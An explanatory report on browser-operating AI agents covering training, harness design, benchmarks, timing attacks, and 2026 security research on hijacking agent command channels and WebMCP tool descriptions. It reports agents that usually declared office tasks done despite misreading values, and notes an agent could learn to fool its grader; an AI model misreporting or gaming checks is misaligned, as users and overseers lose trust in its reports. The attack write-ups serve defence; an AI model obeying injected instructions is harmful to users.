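A model trained only on ordinary text learns from many descriptions of booking restaurants but hardly any examples of the clicks involved. People publish enormous quantities of articles and computer code, but they rarely publish a record of what was on their screen, what they thought and where they clicked. ByteDance names this shortage as one of the main obstacles to training UI-TARS-2.

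It began with a general language model and continued its training on software tutorials, instructional videos, recorded demonstrations and its own data. Much of the public material listed actions without the reasons for them. Models trained on this material tended to copy procedures superficially, and their reasoning was unreliable.

ByteDance collected the reasons by installing recording software on annotators' own computers. It first asked people to explain their actions afterwards, but they could rarely reconstruct what they had been thinking. It then had them think aloud while they worked, and software matched the transcribed speech to the clicks. Some annotators were experts, while others were beginners who learned an unfamiliar program by trial and error, because an agent also needs examples of what to do when it does not know how to proceed.

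Training on such records teaches the model to imitate people. The model receives the goal, history and observation from one moment in a session, and training raises the probability it assigns to what the person did next. But people who know a program make few mistakes, so the records contain few of the situations that the model's mistakes will create. For example, they may include no session in which someone opened the wrong month in a calendar and had to return to the right one.

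To address this, ByteDance had the latest version of UI-TARS-2 propose actions, along with its reasoning, at each step. An annotator either accepted a proposal or replaced it with a better thought and action. The recorded sessions therefore included the screens that the model's own choices led to, with human corrections where it went wrong.

### Learning from outcomes

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task itself, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. No one has to demonstrate the task, but something has to check whether the attempt succeeded. ByteDance used three kinds of tasks, and this check is much more reliable for some than for others.

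Browser games were the easiest to check. A short script reads the score, the level or the remaining lives directly from the game.

For information-seeking tasks, ByteDance generated questions with known answers. Its software took facts from sources such as Wikipedia, removed the most revealing ones and rewrote the rest in vaguer terms. One question was which record label signed a band described by its members' home towns, its singer's previous group and its guitarist's departure. The agent had to find the answer by browsing web pages, without a direct connection to a search service. A language model then compared the agent's answer with the correct one.

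General tasks on 690 websites had neither a script nor a reference answer. After additional training as a grader, UI-TARS-2 graded these attempts itself from the written history and the last five screenshots. This check is weaker because an agent could learn to produce final screens that look successful to the grader. ByteDance also left out websites that require a login, so these tasks gave the model little practice in the private accounts where a browser agent's mistakes do the most harm.

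After each group of attempts, a method called proximal policy optimisation adjusts the model. For every token in an attempt, it calculates r, the token's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. It also estimates the advantage A, which is positive if the attempt went better than expected from that point and negative if it went worse. Training then tries to increase the average of:

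```
min( r × A,  clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × A )
```

The clip function keeps r between two limits. If the upper limit is 1.2, for example, a token that had a probability of 10% gains nothing further once it passes 12%. This prevents a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much at once. ByteDance raised the upper limit relative to the lower one to let rare actions become more common, which encourages the model to try different approaches.

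Reinforcement learning raised UI-TARS-2's score on Online-Mind2Web, a test with 300 tasks on 136 live websites, from 83.7% to 88.2%. The full effect is probably larger, because the version that scored 83.7% had already benefited from earlier reinforcement learning. ByteDance trained the model in several rounds and added its best attempts from each round to the imitation data for the next.

AI companies now also build training tasks from specialised office work. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes a partnership with Ironclad, which makes software for managing contracts. The two companies turn real contracting work into tasks for training and testing. OpenAI wants its models to learn a business's rules, carry out long procedures and check the results against the original request.

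### Keeping track of a long task

Since the model keeps nothing between requests, the harness has to decide how much of the past to send again. The simplest method is to add each new page to the conversation and send all of it every time. With pages of 10,000 tokens, as in Vardanyan's example, each request is one page longer than the last, and the total over 20 steps is:

```
10,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 20) = 10,000 × 210 = 2,100,000 tokens
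```

If the harness sends only the latest page, the total is 20 × 10,000 = 200,000 tokens.

The difference in price can be smaller than this, because providers charge less for text they have recently processed. When a request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its stored work on that text. Vardanyan gives prices for GPT-5.1 of $1.25 per million new tokens and about $0.13 per million reused ones. At those prices, the pages in the example cost $2.63 with full history and no reuse, about $0.50 with full history and as much reuse as possible, and $0.25 when only the latest page is sent. Vardanyan's harness puts the fixed instructions first and the current page last, because a change in the text prevents the reuse of everything after it.

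Reuse makes a long conversation cheaper but doesn't shorten it. Models take longer to answer when the input is long, and they may miss important details. Every model also has a maximum input length, called the context window, which a long task can fill.

Vardanyan therefore discards old pages and keeps the model's notes. The harness retains the last 40 to 50 actions in detail and summarises or removes older ones. After 15 actions, requests with the full history exceeded 43,000 tokens. Requests with compressed history levelled off at about 12,600 tokens. The pages measured were evidently much shorter than 10,000 tokens each, or the full history would have been longer.

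The notes matter most when the agent moves between tabs. In the restaurant example, the harness discards the calendar page when the agent opens the booking page. After that, the only information the model has about the user's weekend is the note "Free on Saturday from 18:00. Busy on Sunday." If the model misread the calendar, no later input will reveal the error unless the agent opens the calendar again.

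Mostafa and Saha's agent keeps even less. It has a record with fixed headings for the goal, the plan, the last three actions, useful facts, checkpoints and dead ends. The list of dead ends gives the address and cause of each failure so that the agent does not return to those pages. The agent discards old screenshots but keeps their captions.

It is still unclear how much an agent should discard, though Enomoto and colleagues' results with earlier pages favour keeping more. OpenAI now tries to avoid the choice in its coding agent, Codex. Codex used to summarise the conversation whenever the context window filled up, and each summary could lose details such as why an earlier attempt had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, Codex can keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows for anything the notes omit. OpenAI introduced this as an experimental feature for Codex, whose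 sessions can be much longer than a browser task such as booking a restaurant.

### What current models can do

Older tests of computer use no longer distinguish between the best models. OSWorld-Verified has 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a system setting. People complete 72.4% of them. gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8* reports a score of 83.4% for the model, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

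Scores on Online-Mind2Web have also risen. In 2025, its creators reported that most commercial agents did worse than an academic system from the year before. UI-TARS-2 reached 88.2% in September 2025. In June 2026, Mostafa and Saha reported 89.47% on 66 hard tasks from the related Mind2Web collection. That figure needs some caution, because 59 successes out of 66 would be 89.39%. They probably counted a slightly different number of tasks.

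Researchers have responded with longer tasks. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), agents needed fewer than 30 steps on average for a task in the original OSWorld and need more than 250 in the new version. The new version has 108 tasks, and a person needs a median of about 1.6 hours to complete one. Most of the tasks require information from at least two programs or services, and the test includes copies of 31 websites.

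Agents' Last Exam covers a wider range of work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes it as more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional fields, which agents do in real software through both the screen and a command line. AutomationBench tests business workflows, and OpenAI lists it under professional work rather than computer use, so its results are only indirect evidence about browsing.

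| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, tasks that work offline, partial credit | GPT-6 Astra: 72.6% | Claude Opus 5: 70.2% | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-6.2 Astra: about 64.5% | Claude Opus 5: 55.5% | – |
| AutomationBench | GPT-6 Astra: 41.4% | Claude Fable 5.2: 51.4% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 53.9% |

Most of these figures come from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost. Since GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%, the newer model's score is about 64.5%. The AutomationBench scores for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon come from an Anthropic table reproduced in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026).

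GPT-6 Astra's score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 includes credit for unfinished tasks, so it is not the percentage of tasks the model finished. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) distinguishes the test's partial accuracy, which averages the credit for each task, from its binary accuracy, which counts only the tasks with full marks. An agent that does most of a job and then sends the invoice to the wrong customer could receive a good partial score. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

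The best agents now make very few mistakes in ordinary office work in a browser. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 8, 2026) reports on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots and could only click and type. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon lost no points through its browser actions. The agents lost points mostly by misreading values on the screen. They usually reported the work as done anyway, so a user who relies on the agent's report would miss most of these errors.

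### Whether the model or the software sets the limit

Vardanyan argues that "model capability does not limit agent performance" and that the design of the surrounding software determines whether an agent succeeds. The main evidence is a November 2025 result on WebGames, a set of 53 small browser challenges that test skills such as comparing prices, dragging objects and reacting quickly. Vardanyan's agent completed 45 of them, or about 85%. People score 95.7%, and the best agent that the test's creators tried scored about 50%.

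The gap between 50% and 85% does not measure the effect of the software alone, because Vardanyan's agent differed from the earlier one in both its model and its harness. The earlier agent combined Browser Use with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vardanyan also attributes part of the result to the main model's reasoning.

The eight failures are more direct evidence against the claim. Five of the tasks required fine vision, such as matching subtle colours or copying a pattern pixel by pixel. Two were arcade games that required reactions in under a second, but the agent needed three to five seconds per action. Only the last, a stacking game, failed because the harness could not move the pointer at a controlled speed. A faster, more precise model might therefore have solved most of these tasks without a change in the architecture.

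Comparisons that keep the model the same show large effects from the software around it, called the harness. UI-TARS-2 answered 7.0% of the English questions in BrowseComp, a difficult test of web research, when it could only operate the screen, and 29.6% when it could also use command-line and other tools. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports an even larger difference on a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that treats all companies' models alike and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which according to OpenAI changes only two settings. ARC-AGI-3 is not a browser test, but the result shows that a harness can leave much of a model's ability unused.

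The choice of model also affects performance. When Guan and colleagues tested different models with the same harness and only screenshots as input, the models' scores differed widely.

Vardanyan's claim was more plausible as advice to developers in 2025, who could redesign a harness but had to wait for a better model. It is too strong as a general statement. When Artificial Analysis repeated its tests on office tasks, weaker models failed consistently. For the best models, replacing the browser with code tools raised the score by only two or three points, though it cut the cost to between a third and a half of what it had been.

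## How clicks, scrolling and form entries are carried out

The model's answer is only text, so the harness has to turn it into an event in the browser. Each tool call names a tool that the harness offers, such as "click", and supplies the details the tool needs.

### From the model's output to the page

In the restaurant example, the model has asked for a click on element 24, the button for 19:00. The harness first checks that it has a tool called "click" and that the request has the right form. At this point it can also apply fixed rules, such as asking the user before a purchase.

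It then looks up number 24 in a table it made along with the last observation. Vardanyan describes this table as a map from short identifiers to DOM elements. Without the table, the model would have to write a technical description of the button's place in the page's code.

Next, the harness has to press the button. A common method is to scroll the button into view, get its current position and size from the browser, and send a mouse press and release at its centre. The browser finds which element is on top at that point and passes the click to the page's scripts, which may change the page, contact the restaurant's server or do nothing.

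Finally, the harness reports the result to the model. If the action failed, Vardanyan's harness sends the new accessibility tree with an error message, such as "Element not clickable" or "Ref detached from the DOM" (the element is no longer part of the page). The model can then try something else. For example, some sites build their own dropdown menus, which don't respond to the tool for choosing an option. After the error, the model can open the menu by clicking it and then click the option.

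When a command returns no error, the browser has accepted it, but the site may still have ignored the click. The model has to detect this from the next observation.

### The basic tools

Vardanyan's agent has 16 tools, which cover most of what a person does with a mouse and keyboard.

| Tools | What they do |
|---|---|
| click | Clicks an element, with options for a double click, a right click or a long press |
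| type | Enters text in a field and can clear the field first |
| select_option, upload_file | Choose from a list; attach a file to a form |
| hover, focus | Rest the pointer on an element; scroll to an element and direct the keyboard to it |
| press_key | Presses a key or shortcut, such as Tab, Enter or the one for copying |
| drag, pan | Drag one element to another; scroll a page, a panel or a map |
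| navigate, navigate_back, browser_tabs | Open an address; go back; open, switch and close tabs |
| wait_for, handle_dialog | Wait for a set time or for some text to appear or vanish; answer the browser's own pop-up dialogs |
| snapshot, take_screenshot | Request a new accessibility tree or an image |

After a click, many pages show a loading symbol for a few seconds, and the waiting tool keeps the agent from acting before the page has finished loading. When clicking fails, the model often uses the keyboard instead, moving to a button with Tab and pressing it with Enter. The snapshot tool can also request the print version of a page, which often leaves out menus and advertisements.

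An agent that receives the whole accessibility tree needs to scroll mainly in maps and in long lists that load more items as the user moves down.

Commercial products have similar tools. According to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, the extension gives its model one tool that returns page elements with identifiers and another that returns only the text, for long articles. A third tool, called "computer", can take screenshots.

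### Element references, coordinates and scripts

The model can specify the target of a click by element reference or by screen coordinates. The main difference is that the harness looks up a referenced element's position at the moment it clicks, while coordinates come from a screenshot that may be several seconds old. If a banner has since pushed the page down by 60 pixels, a click by reference still hits the right button, but a click by coordinates hits whatever used to be 60 pixels above it.

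References also make it easier to enforce rules. Vardanyan points out that the harness can read an element's label before clicking it, so it can block a button containing the word "refund" or "delete" until the user confirms. If the model gives coordinates instead, the harness could look up the element at that position, but not in canvas applications, where the agent needs coordinates most.

References can go out of date too. Suppose the harness gives number 10 to a button labelled "Cancel". The site then redraws part of the page, and in the next observation number 10 belongs to "Delete". If the model's next command uses number 10 based on the old page, the harness clicks "Delete" and removes something the user wanted to keep. This can easily happen because old numbers may remain in the model's history. In Vardanyan's sample history, one note contains "click(ref=42)" from an earlier step.

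Vardanyan's harness therefore adds the observation number to each reference. "Cancel" becomes 1:10, and "Delete" becomes 2:10. If the model uses 1:10 when the current observation is number 2, the harness rejects the reference and the model has to observe the page again. The harness could instead give every element an identifier that it never reuses, but these identifiers would have to be longer, which would add tokens to every line of a tree that may have thousands of lines.

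The harness can also run a small script inside the page instead of imitating a mouse. The script can trigger a button's click function or put text directly into a field. This is fast, and it works on elements that are off the screen or covered by something else. But some sites check a form as the user types, and those checks may not run if the text is inserted without keystrokes. Browsers also mark clicks produced by a script, so a site can ignore them. A script can even press a button that a user could not reach at that moment, which bypasses a safeguard in the page's layout.

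Jiang and colleagues treat scripts as a separate kind of action, alongside operations on elements and humanlike use of the mouse and keyboard. The harness can check a request for one click much more easily than it can predict what an arbitrary script written by the model will do.

### How commands reach the browser

An ordinary web page cannot control the browser or other tabs, so every agent needs software with greater permissions to carry out its commands. One option is a browser extension, which can place its own script in a page to read and change the DOM. With the "debugger" permission, an extension can also use the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the interface that developer tools use to inspect and control the browser. The protocol lets it send clicks and keystrokes that the page receives as if they came from a real mouse and keyboard.

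Varonis' *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers*, published in April 2026, describes how this works in Perplexity's Comet browser. Comet has three built-in extensions, which users cannot remove or switch off from the normal settings page. The first carries out actions, the second displays the chat in a side panel, and the third collects data on how the agent performs. For a simple request, Perplexity's website tells the first extension to fetch a page's content, and the extension returns it as text. For a longer task, Perplexity's server opens a continuous connection to the extension and sends commands such as a left click at certain coordinates or a pause of a certain length.

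A program outside the browser can use the DevTools Protocol as well. Many developers do this through Playwright, an open-source library from Microsoft designed for testing websites. Before clicking an element, Playwright normally waits until the element is visible, has stopped moving, is enabled and has nothing covering it. These checks run automatically when an agent clicks an element through Playwright, but not when it sends a click to coordinates.

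A company that makes its own browser can also build the route for commands into the browser's code. In OpenAI's Atlas, since retired, the application that the user saw was separate from the Chromium engine that displayed web pages. Certain OpenAI web pages could send commands to the engine through Mojo, Chromium's system for passing messages between processes. Microsoft Edge has an internal page with special rights that contains the Copilot website in an iframe. The internal page accepts commands only from Copilot's origin.

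Varonis found more tools in Edge's code than the Copilot chat could use. When a researcher asked Copilot to open google.com, it said it could not. But Edge opened the site when the researchers sent the corresponding command from within Copilot's page. Microsoft had restricted the chat, but the component that carried out commands still accepted this one.

### Several actions in one call

Each tool call normally takes one full pass through the loop. On a long form, most of these passes are unnecessary, because the entry in one field, such as the name, usually doesn't affect the entry in another, such as the postcode. Vardanyan's harness therefore accepts a list of actions in a single call and carries them out in order.

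Vardanyan compared the two methods with GPT-5.1 on a form with 28 fields, including text boxes, dropdown menus and radio buttons.

| | One action per call | Several actions per call |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 38 | 10 |
| Time | 245.1 seconds | 104.5 seconds |
| Tokens | 260,000 | 154,000 |

The number of calls fell by 74%, but time fell by only 57% and token use by only 41%, because each call did more. The average call went from about 6.5 seconds and 6,800 tokens to about 10.5 seconds and 15,400 tokens. The test used only one form, and a task in which each step depends on the last would benefit much less.

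The disadvantage of batching actions is that the model does not see the page between them. On some forms, choosing a country replaces the list of regions below it, so later actions in the batch may refer to fields that no longer exist. Batching also increases the time between the observation and the last action that relies on it. Vardanyan recommends batching only when the agent doesn't need to check anything along the way.

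### The gap between looking and acting

Even a single action relies on an observation that is several seconds old. A typical reasoning step takes 5 to 15 seconds, according to Jiang and colleagues, who studied what happens to agents when the page changes during that time.

The problem has long existed in operating systems, where it is called "time of check to time of use". A program checks that a file is safe and then opens it by name. If an attacker makes the name point to a different file in between, the program opens that file instead. In a browser agent, the check happens when the harness observes the page, and the use happens when the harness carries out the action.

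Jiang and colleagues define the vulnerability with two conditions:

```
s_c ≠ s_u   and   Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)
```

Here s_c is the state of the page at check time, s_u is its state at use time, and a is the action. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that the action refers to when the page is in state s. The first condition means that the page has changed, and the second means that the same action now has a different target. If a new photo loads at the bottom of an article, only the first condition holds. If a pop-up puts "Subscribe Now" where "Continue Reading" was, both hold for a click at that position.

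The attacker in this study controls a page that the agent visits, perhaps through a search result or an advertisement, and decides when the page changes. The page still works normally for people and doesn't need to contain instructions for the model. Often no attacker is needed, because ordinary sites change in the same ways.

The researchers distinguish three types of change:

- **Layout changes** affect which elements are on the page or where they are. Examples include cookie banners, pop-ups and rotating advertisements.
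- **Data changes** leave the elements in place but alter their contents. A ticket may cost $500 when the agent looks and $700 when it clicks, although the user set a limit of $600.
- **Expiring states** make the next step invalid. A one-time password may run out while the model is still deciding what to do with it. The site then issues another, and an agent that is always too slow can repeat this indefinitely.

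To test these changes, they built nine web pages that change on a fixed schedule, each with a clear rule for what counts as a failure. They added five tasks on real websites and ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases.

| Type of change | Constructed cases | Real cases | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Pop-up over a link; rotating advertisement; advertisement that loads in a product's place | Rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon | 7 of 10 in every case |
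| Data | Ticket price; share price; remaining stock; auction bid | Apple's share price; Bitcoin's price; a shared Google Sheets document | 10 of 10 in every case |
| Expiring state | One-time password; CAPTCHA with a time limit | – | 10 of 10 in every case |

The seven agents that failed the layout cases all clicked by coordinates, while the three that passed, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser Use, selected page elements. How an agent specified its target mattered more than what it read. Midscene received structured text about the page but acted by screen position, and it failed in the same way as the agents that saw only screenshots. Comet was not among the ten, but the click commands that Varonis observed also contained coordinates, so it may have the same weakness unless it rechecks the position before clicking.

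Element references help with layout changes because they stay with the element. If a button moves, the click follows it, and if the button disappears, the action usually fails instead of hitting something else. But a reference doesn't record why the agent chose the element. If a ticket price changes, the reference still leads to the correct "Buy" button, even though the agent's reason for pressing it no longer applies. Likewise, a reference still leads to the correct password field when the password has expired.

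A versioned reference may not help either. It shows when the harness has made a newer observation, but the price may change after the latest observation. The harness would have to monitor the page and raise the version number whenever something relevant changed.

These results show that the gap affects very different agents, but they do not show how often it causes losses. The researchers timed the constructed changes to fall within the gap. On their ticket site, the page after the click did not show the new price, whereas many real shops show a total before payment, which gives the agent another chance to notice. The share-price and Bitcoin tasks were also strict, because an answer counted as wrong if the price had changed since the agent read it. A person reading out a live price has the same problem. The promotions on eBay and Amazon are better evidence, because the agents opened a different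 offer from the one in their instructions.

### Checking the page again before the action

To catch changes that occur while the model is generating its response, Jiang and colleagues check the page again immediately before each action. Two standard browser functions record these changes. MutationObserver detects when elements appear, disappear or change their text, and when certain attributes change, such as a link's address or whether a button is disabled. ResizeObserver detects when visible elements change size. If neither function has recorded a change by the time the model responds, the harness carries out the action. Otherwise, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

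The researchers added this check to a sample agent from OpenAI and ran each of the 14 cases ten times, counting a case as a failure if the agent went wrong even once. Without the check, the agent failed every case, even when its instructions warned that pages can change. The warning's failure is unsurprising, because the model cannot notice a change that happens after it observes the page. With the check, the agent failed none of the cases, and each step took less than 0.05 seconds longer.

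A short gap remains between checking a page and clicking on it, because the browser can't do both in one indivisible operation. The researchers measured this gap at about 0.13 seconds, compared with around 10 seconds of planning before. An attacker would have to change the page within that time without knowing exactly when the model will finish.

They estimated the attacker's chances with a simple model. If planning takes between a and b seconds, with every duration equally likely, and the remaining gap lasts w seconds, the best possible chance of success is:

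```
w / (b − a) = 0.13 / (15 − 10) = 2.6%
```

The numbers are for the researchers' own agent, which usually took 10 to 15 seconds. In practice, the attack succeeded less often. It worked in 2 of 1,000 attempts when the page always changed after 13 seconds, and in 3 of 1,000 when the page changed at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds. An attacker also can't keep trying unnoticed, because a change that comes too early stops the agent and alerts the user.

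False alarms are probably the bigger drawback, because the check reacts to almost any recorded change anywhere on the page. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can stop the agent, but they don't report how often this happens on ordinary sites. On a page with live share prices, something changes every few seconds, so an agent that needs ten seconds to think might never be able to act.

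The check also has limits. It covers iframes only if they have the same origin as the page, so it can miss a change within a payment company's form. It also cannot detect a change that happens only on the server, such as a password expiring while the page looks the same. When the check does prevent a wrong action, the agent or the user still has to look at the page again and decide what to do.

A narrower check would cause fewer interruptions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could let an agent submit an action together with a condition, for example that the button still has the same identity and position. The browser would test the condition and click in a single operation, or return an error if the condition no longer held. Another proposal is for the browser to briefly freeze a small part of the page while the agent acts. Browser makers would have to cooperate on both, and a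 condition about the button alone would still not detect a change in price.

After an action, the agent can also have a model compare the new page with the intended result and make a new plan if they don't match. This requires an extra observation and model call at every step, and the model may judge wrongly. The check also comes too late to prevent a purchase that the user cannot cancel.

### Tools that a website offers

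A website can also offer the agent a tool in place of buttons. A proposed web standard called WebMCP provides a way to do this. Its name comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to outside tools. André Cipriani Bandarra announced an early preview of WebMCP on Google's blog for Chrome developers in February 2026.

With WebMCP, a page gives the browser a tool's name, a plain-language description and a list of the inputs the tool needs. The page also supplies the code that runs when an agent uses the tool. For example, a restaurant could offer a tool called "reserve_table" that takes a date, a time and the number of guests. The model would fill in these three values and make one call, instead of having to find the date picker, choose a small cell and work out whether "Continue" is the right button.

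This could also reduce the gap between looking and acting. If an airline's tool had an input for the maximum price, the airline's server could compare that limit with the current price when the request arrived and refuse to sell the ticket at $700. The agent would still need its ordinary tools on sites that don't offer such an input or don't apply it honestly.

Montti (2026) reports in *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* that Google's Chrome guidance warns that attackers can manipulate agents through the tools the agents are built to trust. The model chooses a tool largely by its description, but the site writes both the description and the code, and nothing guarantees that they match. For example, a tool called "check_availability" could make a reservation. The description, and any text the tool returns, could also contain instructions for the model.

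Button labels and tool descriptions can both be misleading, but a label is usually a few words, whereas a tool description is longer and written by the site specifically for models. However, a tool call has named inputs, so the harness can detect that the model is about to send a telephone number or approve a payment. This is harder to detect from a click at a pair of coordinates. A harness that treats a site's tools as cautiously as the site's buttons could benefit from WebMCP without trusting the descriptions.

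### Attacks on the command channel

An attacker who can send commands directly to the component that controls the browser bypasses the model, so the attacker does not need to mislead it and it cannot refuse the commands. Several security companies described such attacks in 2026.

In Comet, the built-in extension accepts messages only from certain websites, including perplexity.ai. The browser checks the sender's origin before it delivers a message, and a page cannot simply fake its origin. But the check does not verify that Perplexity wrote the script that sent the message. If an attacker uses a cross-site scripting flaw to run their own script on a permitted site, the browser will accept that script's commands too. Such a flaw normally affects only the site that has it, but in Comet it could give the attacker control over the whole browser, including tabs in which the user is logged in to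 other sites.

Varonis demonstrated the consequences of such a flaw, although it did not find one on Perplexity's own sites. Comet's tool for fetching page content could also read files on the user's computer. For Edge, the researchers used a server that impersonated the Copilot website. They could then read whatever page the user had open, including a private code repository, and repeat this every few milliseconds.

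Comet did block a simpler attack, which relies on the user clicking a link to Perplexity that contains a ready-made request for the agent. When a request arrives through a link, Comet switches off the agent's tools and allows only ordinary answers. Varonis tried to bypass this restriction and failed. Brave's assistant, Leo, avoids part of the risk by loading its interface from files within the browser instead of from a website, though at the time it could not operate web pages.

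Anthropic's extension had the kind of flaw that Varonis describes. It accepted messages from Anthropic subdomains, one of which contained a component from another company, Arkose Labs. Old versions of this component were still online, and attackers could use one to run a script on the subdomain. According to BeyondMachines' *Anthropic patches ShadowPrompt vulnerability in Claude Chrome Extension*, attackers could then read the user's documents and send email. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.41, released on January 15, 2026, which accepts messages only from claude.ai. Arkose Labs blocked access to the old files.

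A shorter list of trusted sites does not help if the attacker can alter a trusted page, as a browser extension often can. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a set of such attacks, called BragJack, by Gal Weizman of the security company Forever Security. The attacks targeted five products, each of which takes its commands from one trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome. An extension with two common permissions could insert code into that page and send commands as if it were the vendor. The effects depended on what each vendor had allowed its page to do.

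| What the extension could do | Gemini in Chrome | Comet | Edge | Opera Neon | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control the agent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read local files | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Take screenshots | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Use the camera and microphone | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Read the browsing history | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reward from the vendor | $7,000 | $7,000 | $5,000 | $900 | $600 |

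These were demonstrations, and the user would first have to install the malicious extension. Even without an agent, such an extension could do some harm because it can change web pages, but it could not normally read files or turn on the camera.

Google fixed the flaw in Chrome in January 2026, before Weizman published it in March. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated its severity 8.8 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the flaw in Edge, which was rated 4.2, on July 2. The other three findings are not listed in the public catalogue of security flaws, and the evidence for them comes from Forever Security itself. However, all five companies paid a reward, which suggests they accepted the reports.

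LayerX, another security company, reported in May 2026 that a browser extension without special permissions could send commands to Claude in Chrome. Anthropic replied that it already knew of the problem and would fix it in the next version. SecurityWeek reports that the new version added checks that stopped such commands in Claude in Chrome's standard mode. According to LayerX, an attacker could still switch Claude in Chrome to its privileged mode without the user being notified, and continue as before.

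Manifold Security found a related weakness in the extension. Some functions started only after a click, which was meant to show that the user wanted them, but they also accepted clicks generated by a script. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* reports that Manifold notified Anthropic and that the affected code stayed the same through eight updates, up to version 1.0.80 of July 7, 2026.

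The command channel can also extend beyond the browser. Claude Dispatch let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that runs commands on their computer. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman showed in November 2026 that an extension able to control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on that computer. An extension on a home computer could also reach a work laptop if both were signed in to the same Claude account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that the problem will remain because Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork also let a web page direct an agent on the user's machine.

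## Which personal data the agent can reach

An agent can use some personal data that the model never receives. When the harness opens a webmail page, the browser sends the session cookie to the site, but the observation given to the model does not include the cookie. The model therefore cannot type out the cookie, but every click it requests in the mailbox still has the user's authority. The observation does include the emails on the page, so the model could later type part of one into a form on another site.

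### From logins to downloaded files

An agent running in the user's own browser profile can use every session that is already logged in. Each session lasts until its cookie expires or the user logs out. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the feature that lets Gemini operate Chrome can access the same sites as the user, even if the user has not connected the related apps to Gemini. The agent may therefore still be able to open Gmail's web page when the user has refused to connect Gmail to Gemini.

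Saved passwords let the agent start new sessions. With the user's permission, Google's password manager can sign Gemini in to a site without giving it the password. 1Password does the same for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. In both cases the model only triggers the login, but it then sees the pages that the login opens. Saved addresses have less protection, because once the browser has filled one into a form, the agent's next observation of the page will probably include it. Passwords and addresses stay in the browser until the user deletes them.

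Browsing history can include search terms and the addresses of a company's internal pages. OpenAI's Chrome extension needs the user's permission every time it uses the history. If the user agrees, the relevant entries become part of the model's input and stay in the conversation.

Open tabs can give the model more than the user intended to share. Gemini in Chrome receives the content of the current tab and any others the user adds. If one of them is a Google document, Gemini may read the whole file through the user's account instead of only the part in the tab, according to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*. Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, starting with the active tab when the user opens the side panel. Anthropic saves these sessions, so a bank balance visible on the screen can remain stored after the user closes the tab.

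A connector gives the model whatever the connected service returns, such as the text of emails that match a search. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* states that a connected app may also receive relevant parts of the conversation, relevant memories and the user's approximate location. Access ends when the user disconnects the app, but existing chats, files and memories may still contain data from it.

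Personalisation text is what users write about themselves in the settings, such as their job or diet. Providers normally add it to the model's input in every conversation, even when it is irrelevant. It remains until the user deletes it.

Agent memory is harder for the user to oversee because software selects what to keep. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail among its possible sources, so a detail from an email can reach a browsing task even if the agent never opens the mailbox. Deleting the original may not help immediately. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that Gemini may take days to reflect the deletion of an email or photo. The retired Atlas browser also had its own memories, which held facts from the user's browsing but not full pages, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy*.

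In 2025, Ukani and colleagues found that only Claude Computer Use and Browser Use could download files and then work with them. Agents now have wider access to files. OpenAI's built-in browser can start downloads, and its Chrome extension can upload files from the computer if the user turns on a setting. Gemini Spark, Google's agent for longer tasks, can edit files on a Mac in folders the user has connected. The model receives a file's contents only if the harness opens the file. The technology site Notebookcheck points out that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the files ChatGPT stored during it.

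### Where the browser and the model run

For the data kept in the browser, the three places where it can run differ as follows.

| | User's own profile | Separate local profile | Provider's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Claude in Chrome, Gemini auto browse, ChatGPT extension | ChatGPT's built-in browser | ChatGPT's cloud browser, Gemini Spark's remote browser |
| Existing logins | Available | Not available | Not available |
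| Location of new session cookies | User's computer | User's computer | Provider's server |
| Works while the computer is off | No | No | Yes |

Connectors, personalisation text and memory belong to the user's account with the AI provider, so switching browsers does not remove them. Anthropic recommends a separate Chrome profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. This keeps the agent out of those accounts, but it can still read emails from the bank in a connected mailbox.

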